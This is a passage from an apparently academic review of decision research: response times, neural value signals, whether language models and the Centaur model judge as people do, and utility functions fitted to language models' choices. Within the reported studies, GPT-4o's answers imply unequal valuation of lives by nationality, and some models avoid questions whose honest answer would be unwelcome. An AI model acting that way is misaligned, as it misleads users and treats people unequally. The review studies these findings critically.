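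| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

When the return was 0.9, contributors lost a tenth of each unit they gave, and fast players gave more than slow ones, as in the study by Rand and colleagues. When it was 0.3, fast players gave less. The difference was not significant at 0.5, the return Rand and colleagues had used. A researcher who ran only the 0.9 version could have concluded that people are intuitively generous, and one who ran only the 0.3 version could have concluded that they are intuitively selfish.

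A second experiment shows the same effect of preference strength. Twenty-five people each made 70 choices between a selfish and a generous way to split money with someone else. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds on average and generous ones 3.1. But people chose selfishly 64% of the time, and the more often a person did so, the slower their generous choices were relative to their selfish ones. Krajbich and colleagues fitted a utility function to each person's choices and used it to measure how strongly that person preferred the option they took. When preferences were equally strong, selfish and generous choices took about the same time.

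These results undermine the inference that fast choices are intuitive, but they don't show that only one process exists. Krajbich and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that time-pressure experiments provide separate evidence. Krajbich and colleagues also assume that an intuition would favor the same option at every level of return. A dual-process theorist could reply that poor and good returns trigger different intuitions. To test that reply, the theorist would have to state in advance which returns trigger which intuition.

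Responding slowly when nearly indifferent between two options also doesn't show that people compute utilities. When multiplying the attributes gives both options the same value, the relative differences on the two attributes are also equal. Someone who decides by the attribute with the larger relative difference may therefore struggle to pick an attribute on the same pairs that someone who multiplies finds hard.

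A later review, *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, advises against firm conclusions about how response times relate to social preferences. It also points out that the faster of two groups may still be answering slowly enough to deliberate.

### Neurons that track value

Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported in 2006 that single neurons in monkeys tracked the value of what the animals were offered or chose. The monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. If a monkey was equally likely to take one drop of juice A or three drops of juice B, its choices implied that it valued those amounts equally. In the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes, the activity of some neurons varied with the value of one of the juices on offer. Other neurons tracked the value of the juice the monkey chose, so they would respond about equally whether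 it chose one drop of A or three drops of B. The neurons' activity did not depend on which side each juice was on.

Many neuroscientists concluded from such findings that the brain computes utilities, whereas economists had said only that people choose as if they did. Piantadosi and Hayden replied that a process without utilities could produce similar signals. They simulated choices between many pairs of gambles, with probabilities and rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. For each pair, they applied the relative-difference rule and measured how far apart the gambles were on the attribute that decided the choice. This measure does not include the other attribute, yet across all the pairs it correlated .83 with the difference in expected value. A researcher who recorded a neuron that encoded it could easily mistake it for a value signal.

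Brain scans add another problem, because each measurement combines the activity of many neurons. If some neurons track probability and their neighbors track reward, the total may track utility even though no single neuron does.

A correlation of .83 still leaves about 31% of the variation in one signal unexplained by the other. If there is little noise, a researcher could choose pairs of gambles for which the two signals differ most. Piantadosi and Hayden accept that well-designed experiments could separate the mechanisms. They expect someone who uses the rule to show different control signals depending on which attribute determines the choice, and the strongest signs of choosing between attributes when the relative differences are close.

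In a commentary on the paper, Padoa-Schioppa (2015) argued that the simulation does not apply to much of the evidence, because many of the studies used goods that differ in kind, such as juices. Damage to the same brain areas also disrupts economic choices, which suggests they contribute to choosing.

Piantadosi and Hayden supported their lookup-table reply with evidence that the orbitofrontal cortex encodes attributes separately. That makes the rule possible for juices, but doesn't explain all the recordings. A neuron that responds equally to one drop of juice A and three drops of juice B isn't encoding just flavor or just amount. The simulation covered only gambles, so it doesn't show whether the rule would produce such neurons.

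Some apparent value signals may be statistical accidents. In 2018, Lotem Elber-Dorozko and Yonatan Loewenstein examined studies of the striatum, a deeper brain region, in which animals gradually learned which action paid more. The learned value of an action changes slowly over a session, and a neuron's firing rate often drifts slowly too. Two slow drifts will often correlate by chance, but the usual tests treat each trial as independent, so they find too many significant results. With these tests, even neurons recorded in unrelated experiments appeared to encode action values. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein reanalyzed earlier recordings with a method that avoids the problem, they found no evidence that the neurons encoded action values. This concern applies less to the juice experiments, where the offers changed from trial to trial instead of drifting.

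In 2020, Sébastien Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys with electric current. A weak current raised the value of individual offers and shifted choices in the predicted direction. A strong current made choices more variable, which the researchers attributed to disruption of both valuing and comparing. These results are good evidence that activity in the region helps to cause choices, but weaker evidence about what the neurons encode, since stimulating neurons that encoded a single attribute could also shift choices.

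In 2021, Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv made a broader case against value signals, arguing that the brain may not, by default, represent value on a common scale and use it to choose. An animal could instead learn directly what to do in each situation, with rewards strengthening some tendencies and weakening others. These tendencies would usually be stronger for better options, so neurons encoding them would seem to track value. To rule this out, an experiment would have to change an option's value without giving the animal a chance to learn a new tendency.

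### When brain data can separate two models

Suppose two models imply the same probabilities for every sequence of choices. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, gives a formal condition for when brain recordings can still distinguish them. Let a be the sequence of choices, n the recordings and M a model. By the rules of probability,

P(a, n | M) = P(a | M) × P(n | a, M)

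The first factor on the right is the same for both models, so only the second can separate them. Zhu assumes that each recording is some function of the model's internal variables, plus random noise that behaves the same way under both models. The noise Zhu allows can make a difference in the encoded variables harder to detect but cannot remove it. Neural data therefore separate the two models exactly when the models imply different distributions of the encoded variables, given the choices. Zhu states this condition for one moment at a time, but it should cover the whole sequence, because two models could imply the same distribution at each moment and still differ in how the variables at one moment relate to those at the next.

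The two pairs of rescue plans provide an example. Suppose a neuron fires more when the difference that decides the choice is larger:

| What the respondent does | Deciding difference, first pair | Deciding difference, second pair | Stronger signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies | 15 | 15 | Neither |
| Adds logarithms | 0.22 | 0.18 | First pair |
| Uses the relative-difference rule | 0.40 | 0.57 | Second pair |

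The three respondents make the same choices, but their signals would distinguish them. The researcher doesn't need to know how much faster the neuron fires as the difference grows, because the respondents rank the pairs differently. Zhu shows that if two models ranked all cases the same way and differed only in the sizes of the gaps, the researcher would need a stronger assumption, such as that firing increases linearly with the difference.

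The result also requires researchers to decide in advance which links between variables and recordings they will allow, and to use the same links for both models. Otherwise, someone who favors the multiplicative model could respond to the second row of the table by proposing that the neuron encodes the ratio of the products. Anderson's rival theorist similarly adjusted the processes to suit the representation.

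The proof follows almost directly from the formula, so its main use is to make these conditions explicit. It does not show how many recordings a researcher would need, or whether a human brain scanner is precise enough. Zhu applies the result to two accounts of why adolescents start smoking. In the first, smokers plan rationally over their lives. In the second, cues such as the sight of a cigarette trigger choices that go against their long-run interests. Zhu argues that both accounts can predict the same smoking, response to expected price changes and stated wish to quit. They predict different brain signals when a reward is better or worse than expected, but existing studies of adolescents don't meet the conditions for using those signals to choose between the accounts.

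Even a perfect brain recording could not settle whether a smoker's long-run wishes or momentary desires should count as the smoker's welfare. In Zhu's model, the person evaluating a policy sets that standard, and changing it would not affect the smoker's choices or brain signals.

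## Do AI models that predict human moral judgments reach them as people do?

Language models can often predict how people will judge an action, and some researchers have asked whether the models could stand in for human participants. In 2023, Danica Dillion and three colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 464 scenarios that people had already rated for five published papers. Its ratings correlated .95 with the average human ratings. GPT-3.5 is now long out of date, and much newer models match people's moral ratings at least as closely.

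A model can reach a correlation of .95 with people's moral ratings without making any fine distinctions if most of the actions on the list are atrocities or acts of heroism. Suppose a respondent gives every good action the same high rating and every bad action the same low rating. If people's ratings are spread evenly from −10 to 10, the respondent's ratings correlate .87 with them. If half of people's ratings lie between −10 and −6 and the other half between 6 and 10, the correlation is .99.

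Sarah Schröder and colleagues ran a harder test in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025). They took items like those Dillion's team had used and changed a word or two to greatly alter the meaning. For example, an item about cutting off a local elder's beard to shame him became one about cutting it off to shave him. People's ratings changed a lot, but the models' ratings changed much less, as if they were still rating the original sentence. Different models also often disagreed about the new items.

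This suggests that the models relied partly on how closely a sentence resembled familiar ones. On the original items, resemblance and meaning would have led to similar judgments, so the correlation with people's judgments could not show which a model was using. But the models Schröder's team tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well distinguish shaming from shaving.

### Moral judgment leaking into grammar

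Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether people and models differ in judgments that have nothing to do with morality. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with more and more grammatical errors. One version of "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" was "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes." One group of people rated how moral each action was, and another group rated the grammar. The two sets of average ratings were practically unrelated, with a correlation of .05.

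Language models rated the same sentences on both scales. These are the correlations for five of them:

| Model | Moral ratings with people's moral ratings | Grammar ratings with people's grammar ratings | Grammar ratings with people's moral ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | .99 | .96 | .09 |
| Qwen3 32B | .98 | .95 | .04 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .98 | .80 | .40 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | .97 | .72 | .45 |
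| Gemma 2 9B | .91 | .48 | .37 |

The moral ratings of Qwen3 32B and Qwen 2.5 7B agree with people's about equally well. But Qwen 2.5 7B gave lower grammar ratings to sentences about bad actions. It rated the grammar of a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop −3.77, and that of one about spending retirement money on clean water 9.29. Cho and colleagues considered whether the model was just reacting to unusual text, since crimes and grammatical errors are both rare. The link between its moral and grammar ratings remained after they controlled for the probability the model assigned to each sentence.

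They then examined the internal activations of several open models. To find a direction that represents morality, they averaged a model's activations over 48 sentences about good actions, did the same for 48 about bad actions, and subtracted one average from the other. They found a direction for grammar in the same way. They scored each test sentence by how far its activations lay along each direction. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the morality and grammar scores correlated at .75 in the layer where the overlap was greatest.

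To test whether this overlap affected the answers, Cho and colleagues reversed the morality component of the activations while the model was rating sentences. As expected, the correlation between its moral ratings and people's fell, from .92 to .68 on the scenarios from Dillion's study. But reversing the component in the middle layers moved the model's grammar ratings closer to people's. This is good evidence that moral information was interfering with the grammar ratings, although the size of the effect varied by layer and reversing other directions might have a similar effect.

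Cho and colleagues also found that morality affected ratings of economic value. Each action sentence in this test mentioned an irrelevant object, such as a cheap or an expensive watch. Qwen 2.5 7B's economic ratings correlated .73 with the morality of the action and only .30 with the object's price (on a logarithmic scale). Even for GPT-5.4 Nano, which rated grammar much as people do, the correlations were .46 with morality and .61 with price. These results are harder to interpret because no people did the task. A model asked for the economic value of a sentence about a watch and a kidney donation might reasonably take the donation into account.

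The study shows that some models' representation of morality has effects that people's does not, which nobody could have discovered by checking moral ratings alone. But the interference ran in one direction. Grammar and price had almost no effect on the moral ratings, so the study doesn't show that the models reach their moral verdicts in an inhuman way.

### Centaur

The models in these studies learned about human judgment mainly from ordinary text. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model directly on people's choices. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into plain language, including the instructions, what each participant saw and every choice they made. The collection, called Psych-101, has more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then continued training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model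 from Meta, on these transcripts (a process called *fine-tuning*) and named the result Centaur.

Centaur is a model of cognition in general. Most of its training data concern learning, memory and decisions such as which of two slot machines to play. Binz and colleagues tested it on held-out data from 10% of the participants, and then on experiments that differed more and more from the training set. One way to express the results is the typical probability (a geometric average) that each model gave to the choice a person actually made:

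| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialized cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, same experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Slot machines with a third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a new domain | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur predicted new participants' behavior better than the specialized models in all but one experiment. It also did well on six other kinds of experiment that were not in its training data, including one on moral decisions. Its uncertainty about each choice helped predict how long people took to respond, and its internal activations predicted brain scans better than Llama's did.

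Binz and colleagues said that Centaur can predict and simulate human behavior in any experiment that can be expressed in natural language. They described turning it into a finished theory of the mind as the next step. They also suggested studying how Centaur represents information and using the results to form hypotheses about how people represent it. Those hypotheses would be no better than guesses unless Centaur works somewhat as people do, and several groups of critics doubt that it does.

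### What the critics tested

Jeffrey Bowers, who had earlier accused Bayesian modelers of telling just-so stories, led one response, *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025). He and his colleagues argue that Binz and colleagues did not test the model severely, that it has none of the basic limits of human cognition, and that its predictions would explain little even if they were right. According to a *Science* news story, republished by Kritik Bakis as *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), they found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and that it could be prompted to respond within a millisecond. Although Centaur was built to predict choices, the claim about "any experiment" covers these tests, because memory span and reaction time are standard experiments that anyone can describe in words.

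Other critics asked what information Centaur uses. People's choices follow patterns that have little to do with the task, such as a habit of repeating the last answer. If someone rejects the harmful action in 18 of 20 moral dilemmas, a program given the first ten answers can predict most of the others without the text of the dilemmas. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, separated a participant's earlier choices from the task description. On some tasks, Centaur beat the specialized models even without the task description, and on others it did worse than they did without the earlier choices.

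Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran similar tests on the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. They removed the instructions in one version, removed everything except the sequence of keys the participant had pressed in another, and replaced the instructions with an order always to output the letter J in a third. Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or false, and on two when it saw only the keys. Liu and Ding concluded that it does not truly understand instructions.

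The test with the letter J is weaker evidence for this than the other two. The transcript shows a participant who keeps pressing keys other than J, so a person asked to predict the next one would ignore the instruction too. Centaur was trained to predict participants, not to obey instructions. The version with only the keys is harder to dismiss, although it also reflects badly on the specialized models, which had the whole task available but predicted less accurately than Centaur did from the keys alone. Centaur also did best on all four tasks when it had the original text, so it was using more than habits.

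Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested how much such models use beyond a participant's earlier choices. They trained 14 smaller language models the same way as Centaur, then kept each participant's choices in the transcripts but replaced the details of the feedback and of what the participant had seen with generic placeholders. Across 27 experiments, the models lost 75.7% of what they had gained from training and predicted worse than chance. Some of the loss may have occurred because the models had not seen the placeholders in training, but a model that relied only on earlier choices would have lost much less.

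A participant's history is enough to beat the older models on some tasks, but models like Centaur also use the content of the task. These models may use the same information as people but process it differently, and Oh and Gobet say that they explain nothing about how a person generates a choice. Oh and Gobet also found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted new participants in the familiar experiments just as well as their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur did. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, only three of the 14 models did better than the best language model not trained on human choices.

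### Predicting the next choice or playing the whole game

A model that predicts each choice from a real person's earlier ones uses updated information about that person's behavior every time. Suppose a participant plays one slot machine 55 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and plays the other for the remaining 45 rounds. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the rule is used to generate the choices after the first, it picks the first machine in all 100 rounds.

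Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, therefore had Centaur play by itself, with its own choices added to the transcript instead of a person's. In a game where the better machine changes halfway through, Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. Llama predicted individual choices less well but switched more as it should. (The choices in this game came from a simple learning model, not from people.)

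In a second game, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, because what they learn will be useful for longer. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as the specialized model, but did not show this difference when it played. On a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, Centaur did worse than the specialized model at both predicting and playing, and made many more errors than people.

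Binz and colleagues had also used the second game but reached the opposite conclusion. They reported that Centaur earned about as much as people did, 54.1 points against 52.8, and explored in a similar way. They compared average rewards and a fitted measure of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how choices changed with the number of rounds left, which the game was designed to reveal. A player can earn a typical score without responding to how many rounds are left. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, warn more generally that a model can fit well overall and still fail on the contrasts that an experiment was built to test.

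The brain scans don't settle the matter either. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tested other models on one of the tasks that Binz and colleagues had used to compare Centaur with people's choices and brain activity. Language models given only a description of the task predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and models with no training on the task also matched the brain scans closely. If such different models all resemble brain activity to a similar degree, the resemblance is weak evidence that Centaur's training made it think like a person.

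Binz and Schulz, two of Centaur's creators, have since built a model that meets some of these objections, though they don't present it as a reply. In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (2026), they call Centaur a black box and say that fitting choices is necessary but not sufficient for a model of cognition. Their new model, CORE, consists of layers of memory that store the difference between what the model predicted and what occurred, and that forget at a rate that depends on the context. It has about 100,000 times fewer parameters than Centaur, yet it predicted held-out choices better in 47 of 62 studies. Part of that advantage may come from its training data, a newer collection called Psych-201.

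Binz and Schulz also had CORE play through experiments by itself, and it reproduced 50 of 67 effects that the original studies had found in people. It did worst on language and social judgment, where it reproduced 7 of 12. One of the effects it missed comes from moral dilemmas like the footbridge case, where people's answers depend on how the question is worded. Binz and Schulz suspect that CORE lacks the knowledge of language and the world that people bring to such tasks, since it was trained only on transcripts of experiments.

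### The facsimile problem

Someone who wants moral advice from an AI system may not care whether it thinks as people do, but will care whether it gives the right answers for good reasons. Julia Haas and colleagues, in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), distinguish moral performance (giving appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate). The *facsimile problem* is that a model may only imitate moral reasoning it has seen in its training data, and its ordinary answers would look the same whether or not it did.

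Haas and colleagues propose tests that should distinguish imitation from competence. One is to push a model to change its answer without giving it a good reason, and see whether it does. Another is to present unfamiliar cases that resemble a well-known one only on the surface. For example, a man might donate sperm so that his son can have a child. A competent judge might worry about how the child would be affected by having a grandfather who is also its biological father. But objections to incest don't apply, because nobody has sex with or conceives a child with a relative. A model that brings up incest is probably responding to the surface resemblance. They also suggest examining the steps by which a model arrives at its answer.

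People would probably fail some of these tests. The effect that CORE missed is an example, since a competent judge should give the same answer however the question is worded. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues told people about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using contraception, and are not harmed by it. Many people condemned it, gave reasons that the story had ruled out, and kept to their verdict when an interviewer pointed this out. They seem to be reacting to the word "incest", as the model in the sperm donation case might be. Edward Royzman and colleagues later found that many participants did not believe that no harm would follow. If so, those participants were responding to a relevant consideration, and a researcher should check what a model infers from a story before concluding that it has failed.

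The tests therefore measure competence, not similarity to people. A model that ignored the wording of moral dilemmas would do better than people on a test of competence, but it would be a worse model of how people judge, because wording affects people's judgments. To test similarity with the same cases, a researcher would also have to give them to people and check whether the model makes the same mistakes, as Schröder's team did with their reworded items.

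### Using a black box to improve a readable model

An opaque model can help to explain people's judgments even if it works nothing like a person. Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths showed how in *Scaling up psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2020). Their data came from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. It has collected about 40 million decisions, of which they used a part. The method has five steps:

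1. Train a neural network on the decisions until it predicts new ones as well as possible.
2. Fit a simple model that a person can understand, such as one that gives each kind of character a value and adds the values up.
3. Find the dilemmas where the two models' predictions differ most.
4. Look for something these dilemmas have in common, add it to the simple model, and fit that model again.
5. Repeat until the simple model predicts nearly as well as the network, then test the discoveries separately.

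The third step compares the simple model with the network rather than with the raw decisions, which would often mislead. Suppose the simple model predicts that 50% of people will spare the first group in a particular dilemma, but only five people have faced it and four of them spared that group. The difference could be due to chance, because even if people in general are evenly split, four or more out of five will spare the first group 19% of the time. The network has learned from thousands of similar dilemmas, so if it also predicts about 50%, the difference is probably due to chance. If it predicts 80%, the simple model is probably missing something.

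Agrawal and colleagues improved the simple model, which assigned values to individual characters, by adding principles about how whole groups differ, for instance in age or sex. They also discovered and separately confirmed more specific patterns, including that people hold children less responsible than adults for crossing the road illegally.

The network only has to show which decisions are predictable, so its mechanism doesn't matter, but the information it uses does. If it used each visitor's habits to predict their decisions, the simple model would seem to be missing a moral principle when it was only missing a record of that visitor's earlier clicks.

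Binz and colleagues used Centaur in the same way, on a study of choices between products. Participants saw whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had approved of each of two products. A language model suggested that people choose the product with more approvals and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. This strategy predicted the choices better than the three in the original study, but much less well than Centaur (AIC 181.7 versus 72.5, where lower is better). Binz and colleagues examined choices that Centaur predicted and the strategy did not. In all of them, people had chosen a product with fewer approvals but the support of a more reliable expert. Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the strict order of the two rules with a weighted average, and the AIC fell to 71.7. The new model matched Centaur without using a record of earlier choices, so the strategy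 probably hadn't done worse because it ignored habits.

Binz and colleagues took this as evidence that people combine heuristics instead of weighting the experts and adding. But they had written each heuristic as a weighted sum. Counting approvals gives each of the four experts a weight of 1. Following the most reliable expert gives them weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so the first outweighs the other three together. If the new model takes an average of the two scores with 80% of the weight on the second, the result is also a weighted sum, with weights of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. A person who combines the heuristics this way makes the same choices as one who gives the experts those weights and adds. The weighted-sum strategy that lost the comparison had fixed weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so its loss is evidence only against those weights, not against weighting and adding in general.

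## Does a well-fitting utility function show what a language model values?

Researchers have also fitted utility functions to the choices of language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that such functions predict the choices of large models well, and concluded that the models have values of their own. They proposed a research program of the same name to measure those values and change the objectionable ones.

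Their method has six steps:

1. Write 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%".
2. Show a language model two outcomes, labeled A and B, and ask which state of the world it would prefer. The model must answer with one letter.
3. Repeat the question, usually ten times in each order, and count how often the model chooses each outcome.
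4. Fit a formula that gives every outcome a mean utility and a variance.
5. Find new pairs whose fitted means are close and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons, ask about those, and fit again. (Asking about all 124,750 possible pairs would be expensive.)
6. Check how well the formula predicts held-out answers.

The formula is a *Thurstonian model*, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who introduced the idea in 1927. It treats an outcome's utility as varying from one question to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is

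P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fall in poverty has a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 0.64, and the kayak has a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.36. The difference in means is 0.8 and the square root is 1, so the probability is Φ(0.8) = 0.79. The model should choose the fall in poverty in about 16 of 20 answers. If both variances were four times as large, the probability would drop to 0.66.

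Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models, all from 2024 or earlier. The formula predicted larger models' answers better, and those models also had firmer preferences and fewer intransitive cycles, like those Tversky looked for in people's choices. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. Their utilities for gambles were close to the average utility of the possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

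The most striking results were "exchange rates". GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. To calculate such a rate, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country,

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives, and looked for the numbers at which two countries' curves have equal utility. Suppose a is 0.5 for both countries and one Japanese life has 1.15 more utility than one American life. It then takes e^(1.15/0.5), or about ten, American lives to match it. If a were 1, the same gap between the countries would give a rate of only 3.2. A high exchange rate can therefore mean that a model's answers depend heavily on nationality, or that they depend little on how many people live.

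Mazeika and colleagues inferred from these results that value systems "emerge" in language models as they grow, and wrote of "genuine internal utilities". But the results on coherence, gambles, open-ended questions and exchange rates all come from the models' answers. The only evidence from internal activations is that of linear probes, which the researchers trained to predict the fitted utilities. As with representation theorems, orderly choices show that a utility function can describe those choices, but they don't show that the model computes one.

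They also tried to change a model's values through its answers, by training a small Llama model to give the answers of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. They describe this as reshaping the preferences underneath the model's behavior. But the training rewarded particular answers, and the test used questions of the same form, so a change in answering habits would produce the same improvement.

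The treatment of order effects raises a similar problem. On close pairs, some models nearly always chose the option labeled A, or nearly always B, regardless of which outcome had that label. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way to express indifference when a question doesn't allow it. Their evidence is that the formula fits much better when they average over both orders, which turns "always A" into an even split. But a simple bias toward one letter would also cancel out in the average, and it too would appear mainly on close pairs, because a strong preference would override it. The better fit is a good reason to average, but it doesn't show whether the model is expressing indifference or is just biased toward a letter.

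### Do preferred outcomes affect what a model does?

If a preference is more than a pattern of choices, it should have other effects. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) looked for one such effect in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted Thurstonian utilities to seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, using outcomes about countries, religions, animals and public policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

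Zhou and Ackerman then had each model write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translate from Chinese. The instructions described a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome it had ranked highly and once for one it had ranked low. Three other language models judged which piece was better without seeing the outcomes. For comparison, Zhou and Ackerman also varied the instructions in other ways:

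| Version expected to differ | Compared with | Share of wins, ties excluded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Direct request for effort | No such request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, etc.) | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause | No cause mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

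The models did no detectably better work when an outcome they preferred was at stake. They could have done better, since they did when asked, and the judges could recognize better work. A larger gap in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. The models did no better work with the prospect of saving 1,000 people than in a competition with nothing at stake.

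Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the fitted utilities do not represent desires that motivate models as similar preferences might motivate an animal. That is reasonable if "motivate" means inducing extra effort on these tasks. But valuing an outcome need not make someone work harder on an unrelated task to get it. A translator who would much rather save 1,000 people than ten might translate a contract equally carefully whether the work would save 1,000 or ten, because they always work to the standard the client requests. Developers train language models to follow instructions, so models may adjust their effort only to what the user asks for. They might also treat the sponsor as fictional, or doubt that a slightly better essay would change who wins.

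The models did worse work for harmful causes, so they did not simply ignore the sponsor. However, Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid supporting, so the worse work could be a partial refusal and doesn't show that the models weigh outcomes in general. The null result rules out a large average effect of fitted utilities on effort, but fitted utilities might still predict other actions. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

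Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, connected preference to action more directly by giving 20 models a choice between two tasks and having them start on the one they chose. The models had stable preferences, many of which they shared. They tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as alphabetizing, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Based on the fitted scores, they would choose an otherwise similar question over one of these about 86% of the time. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, as Mazeika and colleagues had found with hypothetical outcomes.

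These choices at least determine what the model does next, but the reason for them is less clear. Nearly every model's favorite questions invited the kind of text models write when they can write anything. Wang and colleagues call this a preference for "leisure", but they used a language model to write those questions, while people wrote the questions in the other categories. The models also preferred well-written questions, so some of their apparent preference for leisure may be a preference for polished prose. Nor does a model's preference for some tasks over others show that it acts on a preference for Japanese over American lives.

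### One ranking or several?

The Thurstonian model gives each language model a single ranking of outcomes and attributes its inconsistent answers to noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested a common version of this model, in which the noise is the same for every option. They asked seven models with downloadable weights to compare every pair of 50 items in four sets. Two sets called for opinions (which joke is funnier, and whom a self-driving car should sacrifice) and two for facts (which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life).

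Their test uses a condition called *strong stochastic transitivity*. Suppose a respondent chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. The condition requires that they choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates:

P(A over C) ≥ max[P(A over B), P(B over C)]

If a respondent chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the condition requires them to choose A over C at least 80% of the time. The condition follows from a single ranking with independent, identical noise. Each option has a score θ, and the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the gap θ(A) − θ(B) and rises with it. Since A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, the gap between A and C is at least as large as either of the other two. The respondent must therefore choose A over C at least as often as they choose A over B or B over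 C.

In nearly every combination of model and item set, Chawla and colleagues found larger violations than such noise could explain. Violations remained when they analyzed each wording and order of the question separately. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

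Chawla and colleagues say that no single utility, however noisy, can explain these inconsistencies. That goes too far, because their test assumes equal noise for every option. The formula that Mazeika and colleagues used gives each outcome its own variance, and it can violate the strong condition with just one ranking. Let A, B and C have means of 1, 0 and −0.5, and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5:

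| Choice | Difference in means | Square root of summed variances | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 1 | 84% |
| B over C | 0.5 | 3 | 57% |
| A over C | 1.5 | 3 | 69% |

The strong condition requires at least 84% in the last row. C's utility varies so much that the model often chooses it, even over A. The formula still satisfies *moderate* stochastic transitivity, which requires only that the third rate be at least the smaller of the first two, which is 57% here. This follows from a result in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) about models that divide a difference in utility by a measure of distance between the options.

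A cycle in which the respondent makes each choice more than half the time is much stronger evidence against the Thurstonian formula, because the formula always gives the outcome with the higher mean a more than even chance of being chosen. If GPT-OSS 20B's choices between the athlete, the executive and the old woman are not a sampling accident, no set of means and variances can reproduce them. But the formula assumes that errors follow a bell curve, and independent errors with other distributions can produce cycles, as with certain sets of dice in which each die usually beats the next and the last usually beats the first.

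Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model's answers come from a mixture of several rankings, each consistent in itself. For each answer, the mixture picks ranking k with probability π(k) and then chooses between options i and j by the scores in that ranking:

P(i over j) = Σ π(k) × [α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) / (1 + e^(−[θ(i,k) − θ(j,k)]))]

Here α(k) is the chance of a purely random answer. Mixing rankings can produce a cycle in the model's overall choices even when no single ranking contains one. Suppose a model uses the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each a third of the time, with no other noise. Two-thirds of the time each, it then chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Condorcet described the same paradox in elections in the eighteenth century.

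Chawla and colleagues checked the mixture for overfitting by holding out a fifth of the pairs at a time, along with all the answers about them. The mixture predicted the held-out answers at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, and did best on moral dilemmas and half-lives. But one ranking was sometimes enough. The method found only one in Gemma 4 31B's answers to the moral dilemmas, and nearly five in DeepSeek-R1 14B's.

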